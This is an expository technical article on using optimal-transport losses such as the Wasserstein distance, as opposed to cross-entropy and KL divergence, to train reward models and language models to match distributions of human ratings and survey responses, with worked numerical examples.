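# Optimal-transport losses for matching a model to a distribution of preferences or rewards

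## What does it mean to match a distribution of preferences or rewards?

Developers train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns from these judgments to score responses. The policy, which is the language model that writes the responses, then learns to write ones that score highly. But people disagree, and a model can learn to predict the spread of their judgments, such as the share of raters who would call an answer helpful, how replies to a survey question would divide among the options, or the range of reward values different people would give a response. The spread that the model should reproduce is the target distribution. The model is trained to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its prediction is from the target. The usual losses, cross-entropy and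 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, while losses from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another by moving probability as efficiently as possible, also depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

If 70% of raters approve a response and 30% reject it, dataset builders commonly record only the majority label, "approve". They would record the same label if 51% or 99% had approved, so the label doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. A model that learns to predict the label perfectly will put all its probability on approval, even though three in ten raters rejected the response.

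That would do little harm if the dissenting votes were careless mistakes, but most of them seem to reflect differences in what people want. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of paired responses, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Raters diverged on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers reviewed samples of these disagreements by hand and traced most of them to taste or vague prompts. For example, raters disagreed over a 356-word and a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces because they wanted different lengths. Mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample, so some of the disagreement comes from raters missing errors or weighing them differently.

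### Reward models and pairwise choices

The standard reward model learns from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

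$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The loss for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common kind of reward model. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters who supplied the comparisons agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

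Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. If training keeps every vote, the average loss on the pair is $-0.7\log P - 0.3\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the model's probability that A is preferred. This loss is lowest at $P = 0.7$, which means a score difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If training keeps only the majority's choice, the loss is $-\log P$, which keeps falling as the score difference grows. No finite difference minimizes the loss on this pair, so only the other examples and the short length of training limit the difference.

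A Bradley–Terry model can therefore represent a split vote between two responses, but not disagreement about a single response. If every rater finds A passable, while half love B and half hate it, each response wins half the comparisons. The two then get equal scores, which don't show which one is divisive.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when something absent from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the choices, single scores learned from enough comparisons of all pairs rank responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the alternatives. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Answers that mention the grant therefore get low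 scores, and the scores don't show that these answers matter most to a minority of users.

Training on every vote helps less in practice than the arithmetic for one pair suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on either majority labels or all votes, then tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. Both versions favoured one response about as decisively where raters had diverged as where they had agreed. Training on all votes mostly lowered confidence in general. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the average probability of the chosen response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Reward models that predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores directly were only slightly better at distinguishing agreement from disagreement. When they were trained on aggregated scores, their predicted scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed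 and 1.22 where they diverged.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, no finite dataset of pairwise choices, however large, identifies the distribution of their preferences. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Any estimate of its spread from pairs alone therefore depends partly on assumptions about the distribution's shape, which is one reason to collect ratings of each response directly.

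### Kinds of target

Surveys and rating scales show what share of responses falls in each of several ordered categories. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) uses 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, many with options that run in a clear order from "A great deal" to "Not at all". The target for each question is the share of respondents who chose each option. HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale has the same form.

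Other judgments give shares over unordered categories. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people label whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The task does not order these labels, though one could put "neither" in the middle. Some sets of categories have a partial order. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines three levels of helpfulness with two of harmlessness to make six categories. A helpful, harmless answer clearly ranks first, but the designer has to decide whether an unhelpful, harmless answer ranks above a helpful, harmful one.

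A target can also be a distribution over numerical reward values rather than a list of shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output such a distribution for each response. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does too, and its distribution may have several peaks, so a response that divides raters into two camps can have one peak for each camp.

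### Measuring the mismatch

For a target over $K$ categories, the network's last layer produces one unrestricted number per category, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The $q_i$ are all positive and sum to 1. With two categories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Santurkar and colleagues obtained a language model's distribution of answers in the same way, by exponentiating the log probabilities of the answer letters and rescaling the results to sum to 1, excluding refusals.

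Write $p$ for the target and $q$ for the prediction. Cross-entropy is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

and the forward KL divergence, with the target in first place, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives $H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ is the entropy of the target. The entropy does not contain $q$, so any change in the prediction moves both losses by the same amount, and whatever minimises one minimises the other. The minimiser is $q = p$. Because $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$,

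$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{p_i>0} p_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_{p_i>0} (q_i - p_i) \;\le\; 0$$

so the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. For the 70/30 response, with natural logarithms, a prediction of 90/10 has a cross-entropy of 0.765 and a KL divergence of 0.154. At the correct prediction the cross-entropy is 0.611 and the divergence is zero. The remaining 0.611 is the raters' disagreement, which no prediction can remove.

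The problem with majority labels is therefore the target, not cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model matches whatever target the developer supplies. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compare several ways of supplying survey replies to a language model. One gives the most popular option a target of 1 and the rest 0. Another repeats each answer in proportion to its frequency, which leads to the same average cross-entropy as using each answer's share of the replies as its target. Suh and colleagues use the shares directly, with forward KL as the loss.

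Reverse KL swaps the two places:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Both directions of KL are zero only at $q = p$, but they can favour different predictions when a model cannot match the target exactly. Suppose 49% of raters call a response good, 2% middling and 49% bad, and compare two imperfect predictions: an even third for each category, and 98% on "good" with 1% on each of the others. Forward KL is 0.32 for the even prediction and 1.58 for the lopsided one, which gives only 1% to the "bad" rating that nearly half the raters chose. Reverse KL is 0.68 for the even prediction and 0.63 for the lopsided one, so it slightly favours the lopsided one. Suh and colleagues chose the forward direction because it is large when a common answer gets too little probability.

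The reverse form is also used elsewhere in RLHF for a different purpose. When Li and colleagues train a policy $\pi$, they subtract a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward, with the policy as the first argument and the model from before this stage, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as the second. This term keeps the policy close to its starting point and involves no distribution of human judgments.

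Baan and colleagues use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give any one event. If the distribution for a response is 70/30 and the model predicts 90/10, the total variation is 0.2. It is easier to read than KL and stays finite when a predicted probability is zero. Like cross-entropy and KL, it doesn't change when the categories are reordered the same way in both distributions, whereas the Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

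### Each item, the pool and calibration

"Matching the distribution" can mean at least three things. The strictest is matching every item, so that the predicted shares for each response equal the shares among its raters. Calibration is weaker, requiring only that the observed frequencies among all items with the same prediction equal that prediction. For example, if a calibrated model predicts 70% approval for each of a thousand responses, 70% of the combined votes on them are approvals. Matching the pooled distribution is weaker still, since only the average prediction over all items has to equal the average vote. A model that matches every item is calibrated, and a calibrated model matches the pooled distribution, but a model can match the pooled distribution without being calibrated, or be calibrated without matching every item.

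*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of item, which can be read as two responses, A with 90% approval and B with 10%. A model that predicts 50% for both matches the pooled distribution exactly. It is also perfectly calibrated, because half the votes across all items given a 50% prediction are approvals. But it doesn't help anyone choose between A and B. The paper also shows how to split the average cross-entropy on individual votes into a part due to miscalibration, a part due to giving unlike items the same prediction, and a part that would remain even if the model matched every item. The table applies this split to the constant model, a model that has A and B the wrong way round, and a model that matches both.

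| Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Average prediction | Miscalibration | Unlike items treated alike | Raters' disagreement | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.758 | 0 | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

All three models match the pool. The reversed model has by far the worst loss, but swapping its 0.1 and 0.9 outputs makes it perfect. No such rule can make the constant model distinguish A from B, because it gives both the same output. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes a related point: a calibrated prediction of 50% heads may mean that the coin is fair, or that the model cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Similarly, a calibrated prediction of 50% approval is not by itself evidence that raters are split over the response.

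Results on ChaosNLI show that calibration can be a poor guide to how well a model matches human votes, particularly when calibration is measured against majority labels. Baan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa and measured its expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with how often its predictions agree with the majority label. They then scored an oracle that predicted the exact human vote shares. Its error was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. The oracle always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the numbers going into the softmax by a constant, cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. However, the average total variation between its predictions and the human shares fell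 only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before had a near-perfect match.

Even the oracle matches only the votes that someone collected. We usually want to match the share in a population, but the target is an estimate of that share from a finite number of raters. If 70% of a population would approve a response, four raters drawn at random will all approve it about 24% of the time, and four votes can never produce a share of exactly 70%. Polls use far more people, and Santurkar and colleagues weight respondents to correct for uneven sampling, but some error remains. Suh and colleagues estimated its size by resampling respondents from the same surveys and comparing the new shares with the original ones. On the Pew questions, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.031, compared with 0.178 for a prediction that spreads probability evenly over the options. A model with an error below 0.031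 on those questions may be fitting sampling error.

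## What does the Wasserstein distance measure?

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Each move is counted as the amount moved times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) introduces the problem with Gaspard Monge's eighteenth-century example of a worker who has to shovel a pile of sand into a new shape with as little effort as possible. The distance is also called the earth mover's distance. Monge required everything at one spot to go to a single destination, which can make the task impossible. For example, if every rater gives a response a 5 and the model predicts half 4s and half 5s, turning the raters' distribution into the model's means moving half of the probability at 5 to 4 and leaving the rest in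 place. Leonid Kantorovich allowed such splitting in 1942, and the modern definition follows his version.

### Transport plans

A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount of probability that goes from outcome $i$ in the target $p$ to outcome $j$ in the prediction $q$. The diagonal entries $P_{ii}$ are the amounts that stay where they are. No entry can be negative, and the table has to satisfy two marginal constraints:

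$$\sum_j P_{ij} = p_i \quad\text{for every } i, \qquad\qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = q_j \quad\text{for every } j$$

Each row therefore accounts for all the target's probability at one outcome, and each column adds up to what the prediction has there. A cost matrix $C$ gives the price $C_{ij}$ of moving one unit of probability from $i$ to $j$. The optimal transport problem is to find the cheapest plan:

$$L_C(p,q) = \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij}$$

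With two outcomes there is only one number to choose. Suppose 70% of raters approve a response and the model predicts 90%. If $s$ is the amount of probability that stays on "approve", the constraints fix the rest of the table:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} s & 0.7-s \\ 0.9-s & s-0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0.6 \le s \le 0.7$$

If the distance between approval and rejection is 1, the plan's transport cost is $(0.7-s)+(0.9-s) = 1.6-2s$. The minimum is 0.2, at $s=0.7$, which leaves all the approval in place and moves 0.2 from rejection to approval. Choosing $s=0.6$ gives 0.4, because it also moves 0.1 from approval to rejection and another 0.1 back.

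With five outcomes, the table has 25 entries, and 16 of them are free to vary within limits. Both the cost and the constraints are linear in the entries, so minimizing the cost is a linear programming problem. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, shows that two five-outcome distributions always have an optimal plan with at most nine non-zero entries.

When the costs are distances $D_{ij}$, the minimum is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. A wider family raises the distances to a power $r \ge 1$ and takes the root at the end (textbooks write $p$ for this power, hence the usual name $W_p$, but that letter already stands for the target):

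$$W_r(p,q) = \Big(\min_P \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^{\,r}\, P_{ij}\Big)^{1/r}$$

Peyré and Cuturi prove that $W_r$ is a true distance between distributions if $D$ is a true distance between outcomes, meaning that $D$ is symmetric, is zero only between an outcome and itself, and is never larger between two outcomes than the total distance through a third. $W_r$ then has the same three properties, whereas KL is not symmetric. A designer who fills in a cost matrix by hand can easily break the second condition. If the matrix assigns zero cost to moving between two different answers, the transport cost can be zero for two distributions that split probability between those answers differently.

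### Two errors on a five-point scale

Suppose raters score a response from 1 to 5 and the target distribution is $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6)$. Two models both put too little probability on 5. Prediction A has the missing 0.05 on 4, so it is $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.55)$. Prediction B has it on 1, so it is $(0.15, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.55)$. With the distance $|i-j|$ between ratings, these plans turn the target into each prediction:

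$$P^A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0&0&0&0\\0&0.1&0&0&0\\0&0&0.1&0&0\\0&0&0&0.1&0\\0&0&0&0.05&0.55 \end{pmatrix} \qquad P^B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0&0&0&0\\0&0.1&0&0&0\\0&0&0.1&0&0\\0&0&0&0.1&0\\0.05&0&0&0&0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the off-diagonal entries contribute to the transport cost. Plan A moves 0.05 of the probability mass one step, for a cost of 0.05, and Plan B moves the same amount four steps, for a cost of 0.20. These are the lowest possible costs, so B is four times as far from the target as A in Wasserstein distance, although the forward KL divergence is about 0.012 for both.

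The largest possible $W_1$ on a scale with $N$ equally spaced answers is $N-1$, reached when one distribution is entirely at the bottom and the other entirely at the top. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes the alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues, which divides $W_1$ by this maximum, subtracts the result from 1 and averages over the questions. The division makes questions with different numbers of answers comparable. A perfect match scores 1. On this single question, A would score 0.9875 and B 0.95.

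### Cumulative sums

On an ordered scale, nobody has to search through plans to find $W_1$. Write $F_p(k) = p_1 + \dots + p_k$ for the target's cumulative sum, the share of ratings at or below $k$, and $F_q(k)$ for the prediction's. Now draw a line between ratings $k$ and $k+1$. The target has $F_p(k)$ to the left of the line and the prediction has $F_q(k)$, so any plan has to carry a net amount of $F_p(k)-F_q(k)$ across it. The total amount that crosses is at least the absolute value of that difference. A unit that travels from $i$ to $j$ crosses $|i-j|$ lines, so adding up the crossings at every line gives the plan's cost. Every plan therefore costs at least

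$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_p(k)-F_q(k)|$$

A simple sweep reaches this minimum. It starts at the lowest rating and moves upwards, matching the target's first unmatched probability with the prediction's until nothing is left. This plan preserves order, so probability never crosses the same line in both directions. The amount that crosses each line therefore equals the net amount, and the sum above is exactly $W_1$. The table applies it to the two predictions.

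| Share at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | |
| Prediction A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.00 | |
| Difference for A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Prediction B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.00 | |
| Difference for B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the ratings are not equally spaced, each difference gets multiplied by the gap it spans. Suppose a designer decides that the step from 1 to 2 matters three times as much as the others. Prediction B then costs $3(0.05)+3(0.05) = 0.30$, while A still costs 0.05. The usual choice of $|i-j|$ is a decision too, since it treats the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "neutral". For rewards that can take any value, the sum becomes an integral:

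$$W_1(p,q) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F_p(x)-F_q(x)|\,dx$$

Peyré extends the argument to outcomes arranged as a tree, where cutting any branch also separates the outcomes into two groups. This covers a five-point scale with an extra answer such as "don't know". The designer could attach that answer to the midpoint by a branch of length 2. The distance would then be the usual distance along the scale, with "don't know" replies counted at the midpoint, plus twice the error in the share of those replies.

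### Quantiles

The other powers $W_r$ need quantile functions. The quantile function $Q_p(u)$ gives the value below which a share $u$ of the distribution lies, so $Q_p(0.5)$ is the median. The formula compares the two distributions level by level:

$$W_r(p,q)^r = \int_0^1 |Q_p(u)-Q_q(u)|^r\,du$$

The sweep works because $|t|^r$ is convex for $r \ge 1$. Suppose two equal amounts of probability start at $x_1 \le x_2$ and have to end at $y_1 \le y_2$. We can match them in order, sending $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$, or cross them over. The signed differences add up to $x_1+x_2-y_1-y_2$ either way, but the crossed differences are at least as far apart. By convexity, crossing therefore never reduces the sum of $|t|^r$ over the two differences. Uncrossing every such pair matches the values from lowest to highest, as the sweep does. When $r=1$, the integral is the area between the two cumulative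 curves, measured horizontally instead of vertically, so it agrees with the earlier formula.

For two samples of equal size, $W_1$ is the average gap between their sorted values. If three rewards drawn from the target are 5, 0 and 1 and three drawn from the model are 2, 3 and 1, the sorted lists are 0, 1, 5 and 1, 2, 3. The gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so $W_1$ is 4/3.

The quantile formula also shows that a higher power doesn't always penalize distant errors more. For prediction B, the order-preserving plan moves 0.05 down one step from each of the ratings 5, 4, 3 and 2, instead of moving 0.05 directly from 5 to 1. With $r=1$ both plans have a transport cost of 0.20, so B has at least two optimal plans. With $r=2$ the direct move has a cost of $0.05\times 16 = 0.80$, but the four short moves still total 0.20. $W_2$ is the square root of the lower cost, which gives 0.22 for A and 0.45 for B. B's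 $W_2$ is only twice A's because the middle ratings have some probability that can move down a step. If the target were all 5s, moving 0.05 to rating 1 would give a $W_2$ of 0.89, four times the value for moving it to 4.

### The dual form

Every optimal transport problem has a second version, the dual, which reaches the same number from below. Peyré and Cuturi explain it with an operator who has to ship goods from warehouses to factories and considers hiring a vendor. The vendor charges $f_i$ per unit collected at warehouse $i$ and $g_j$ per unit delivered to factory $j$. The operator accepts only if $f_i+g_j \le C_{ij}$ for every route, so that no shipment costs more than doing it directly. The marginal constraints then guarantee that the vendor's bill is no more than the cost of any plan $P$:

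$$\sum_i f_i p_i + \sum_j g_j q_j = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}(f_i+g_j) \;\le\; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}C_{ij}$$

The theory of linear programs adds that the highest acceptable bill equals the lowest transport cost.

When the cost is a distance $d$, one function can replace the two price lists. Given any acceptable $f$ and $g$, define $h(i) = \min_j\,[d(i,j)-g_j]$. This function changes by no more than the distance between any two outcomes, because each expression inside the minimum has that property. The price condition gives $f_i \le h(i)$, and setting $j=i$ in the minimum gives $g_i \le -h(i)$. Charging $h$ for collection and $-h$ for delivery therefore earns at least as much, and these prices are acceptable too. The result is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula:

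$$W_1(p,q) = \max_{f}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_q[f] \;:\; |f(x)-f(y)| \le d(x,y) \text{ for all } x,y\Big\}$$

Functions that satisfy this condition are called 1-Lipschitz: their values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. $W_1$ is the largest gap between such a function's average under the target and its average under the prediction.

We can use the dual to check whether a proposed plan is optimal. Any plan's cost is an upper bound on $W_1$, and the difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two distributions is a lower bound, so if the two bounds are equal, the plan and the function are both optimal. For the five-point scale, we can use the rating itself, $f(i)=i$. The target's mean rating is 4.00, prediction A's is 3.95 and prediction B's is 3.80. The differences from the target are 0.05 and 0.20, which equal the costs of $P^A$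 and $P^B$, so both plans are optimal.

### The error in expected reward

Suppose each outcome $i$ has a reward $R(i)$, and the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their rewards, $d(i,j)=|R(i)-R(j)|$. The function $R$ then satisfies the Lipschitz condition by definition. So does $-R$. Since $W_1$ is the maximum over all such functions, it is at least as large as the value for either of these two, which gives

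$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[R]-\mathbb{E}_q[R]\big| \;\le\; W_1(p,q)$$

A model whose predicted distribution is within 0.05 of the target in $W_1$ therefore misjudges the expected reward by at most 0.05. If this holds for two responses and the model predicts an expected reward more than 0.10 higher for one of them, that response has the higher expected reward. If the designer chooses a different ground distance and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of it, the error is at most $L\,W_1$. *Convex Distance Operator Transport* (2026) uses the same step to bound the difference between two expected transport costs.

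For predictions A and B, the limit is exact because all the misplaced probability moved in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean but not in $W_1$. If every rater rates a response 3 and the model predicts half 2s and half 4s, the mean is correct, but $W_1$ is 1. A small $W_1$ is therefore a stronger condition than an accurate mean. It also limits the error in other averages, such as the expected shortfall below an acceptable reward, because that shortfall never changes faster than the reward does.

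The guarantee does not cover decisions that depend on whether a continuous reward crosses a threshold. If the true reward is always 0.501 and the model predicts 0.499, $W_1$ is 0.002. But a developer who uses the model to reject any response with a reward below 0.5 would wrongly reject this one every time, because an arbitrarily small change in reward can reverse the decision. This problem disappears with whole-number ratings. Neighbouring ratings are a full unit apart, so $W_1$ limits the error in, say, the share of raters who give a 1 or a 2.

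### Equal costs and total variation

Now suppose that moving probability between any two different answers costs 1. The cost of a plan is then simply the amount that moves, $1-\sum_i P_{ii}$. The amount that stays at outcome $i$ cannot exceed either $p_i$ or $q_i$, and a plan can leave the smaller of the two in place everywhere and send the surpluses to wherever there is a shortage. The minimum cost is

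$$1-\sum_i \min(p_i,q_i) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i| = \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

The first equality holds because $|a-b| = a+b-2\min(a,b)$ and both distributions sum to 1. One remark in Peyré and Cuturi leaves out the factor of one half. Predictions A and B each have a total variation of 0.05, since each misplaces 0.05 of probability and total variation doesn't depend on where that probability goes.

When labels have no meaningful order, $W_1$ is therefore total variation. This applies to the ChaosNLI labels if a designer treats them all as equally different. Frogner, Zhang and colleagues reached equal costs as a limiting case in *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015), where they trained classifiers on a transport loss. They set the cost of confusing handwritten digits $i$ and $j$ to $|i-j|^a$, which approaches 1 for every pair of different digits as $a$ falls to zero.

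When a target has only two categories, as with approve/reject votes or choices between two responses, the costs are always equal because there is only one distance to choose. $W_1$ is that distance times the absolute error in the predicted share, so it contains no more information than total variation. The distances between outcomes can matter only when there are at least three outcomes.

On a scale with $K$ equally spaced ratings, the two measures limit each other. Misplaced probability travels at least one step and at most $K-1$ steps, so

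$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; W_1(p,q) \;\le\; (K-1)\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

Prediction A is at the lower limit and B is at the upper one. The total variation alone implies that each prediction's mean rating is wrong by at most 0.20. $W_1$ tightens that bound to 0.05 for A.

### Distributions with no outcomes in common

If the true reward of a response is always 4.0 and the model predicts 3.9 with certainty, the two distributions share no outcomes. The only transport plan moves all the probability from 4.0 to 3.9, so $W_1$ is 0.1. If the model predicts 1.0 instead, $W_1$ is 3.0. Total variation is 1 in both cases. Forward KL is infinite in both, because it contains the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the predicted probability, which is zero at 4.0. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, object to KL because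 it does not account for how close the predicted outcomes are to the true ones.

The transport cost stays finite because its formula contains no ratios or logarithms of probabilities, and because a valid plan always exists. One such plan spreads each outcome's probability over all destinations in proportion to the prediction, so that $P_{ij}=p_iq_j$. Its cost is an average of the distances between outcomes, which is at most 4 on a five-point scale, and the optimal plan's cost can't be higher. If rewards are unbounded, each distribution must also have a finite average distance from some fixed value. *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (2021) restricts the dual formula to such distributions, since otherwise some 1-Lipschitz functions have no finite average.

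A model that predicts rating categories through a softmax gives every category a nonzero probability, so its KL loss is finite, though it can be very large. Infinite KL is a practical problem when a model outputs a single reward or a few sampled ones. For example, ten rewards from a model and ten from human raters may have no value in common, even if every pair in the sorted lists differs by less than 0.01. The KL divergence between the two samples would then be infinite, while $W_1$ would be below 0.01.

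## What does it register that cross-entropy and KL do not, and when does that matter?

Predictions A and B, from the five-point example, both put 0.05 too little probability on 5. A puts it on 4 and B puts it on 1, which makes B's $W_1$ four times as large. Only the two ratings with errors contribute to forward KL, and the sum is the same for both predictions:

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.55}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.15}\approx 0.0522-0.0405=0.0117 \text{ nats}$$

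(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) The second term depends on the values 0.10 and 0.15 for the rating that got too much probability, but not on whether that rating is 4 or 1.

If every respondent answers "A great deal", a model that always picks "A fair amount" scores no better under KL or total variation than one that always picks "Not at all". Santurkar and colleagues chose $W_1$ for survey answers because of cases like this.

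*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) makes the same case for numerical decisions such as prices and order quantities. It also splits the gap between simulated and human decisions into errors in the mean and in the spread, because a single distance mixes the two. For example, suppose all raters give a response a 3. Predicting all 4s gets only the mean wrong, and predicting half 2s and half 4s gets only the spread wrong, but $W_1$ is 1 in both cases.

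### When both losses lead to the same model

Both losses are lowest only when the prediction equals the target, provided that every pair of distinct answers has a positive cost. If a developer knows the full target, the model can represent it, and training reaches the minimum, both losses give the same result. They differ only in how they rank incorrect predictions.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on survey questions with cross-entropy and then measures the result with the Wasserstein distance.

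In practice, models have limited capacity, data are scarce and training stops early. Suppose training stops when the remaining KL on an item is 0.0117. The model's prediction may then be A, whose mean rating is wrong by 0.05, or B, whose mean rating is wrong by 0.20. The cross-entropy for that item does not favour A over B. A pretrained language model may still tend towards A, since it has probably learned from text that "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" is, but a network that starts from random weights has not learned this.

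### A model that cannot match the target

Bellemare and colleagues point out that the trade-offs between losses show only when the model can only approximate the target. In their example, the outcomes are 0, 1 and 10, and the model must give 1 and 10 the same probability, so its prediction has the form $(1-2s,\,s,\,s)$ for some $s$ between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the outcomes are rewards and their target probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

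The cross-entropy is

$$-0.5\log(1-2s)-0.4\log s-0.1\log s = -0.5\log(1-2s)-0.5\log s$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $1/(1-2s)=0.5/s$, so $s=0.25$. For $W_1$, we need the difference between the cumulative sums at 0, which spans a gap of 1, and at 1, which spans a gap of 9:

$$W_1 = |2s-0.5| + 9\,|s-0.1|$$

Increasing $s$ beyond 0.1 raises the second term by 9 per unit of $s$ and lowers the first by at most 2 per unit. Reducing $s$ below 0.1 raises both terms. The minimum is therefore at $s=0.1$.

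| | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 10 | Mean reward | Forward KL | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.096 | 1.35 |
| Lowest $W_1$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.320 | 0.30 |

Training with KL makes the model's expected reward almost twice the raters' average, because the model assigns 25% probability to a reward of 10, which only 10% of raters chose. Training with $W_1$ makes the expected reward only 0.30 too low, but the model assigns 10% probability to a reward of 1, which 40% of raters chose, and moves the other 30% to a reward of 0. Here $W_1$ is better for ranking responses by average reward, and KL is better for estimating how many raters gave a reward of 0, because it matches that share exactly.

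Which group shrinks depends on the target. If 10% of raters choose 1 and 40% choose 10, the KL solution stays the same because it depends only on the two outcomes' combined share. The $W_1$ solution becomes $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$, which shrinks the group at zero from 50% to 20%. Bellemare and colleagues' target is of this kind, since they report that the Wasserstein solution gives outcome 0 too little probability.

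Temperature scaling can produce this constraint. If a model's raw scores are equal for outcomes 1 and 10 and higher for 0, dividing all three by a temperature changes only $s$. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tests temperature scaling as a baseline on survey questions, and notes that no temperature can fix scores that are in the wrong order. Here, KL is lowest when the odds of outcome 0 to outcome 1 are 2 to 1, and $W_1$ is lowest when they are 8 to 1. Since $8=2^3$, the best temperature for $W_1$ is a third of the best temperature for KL.

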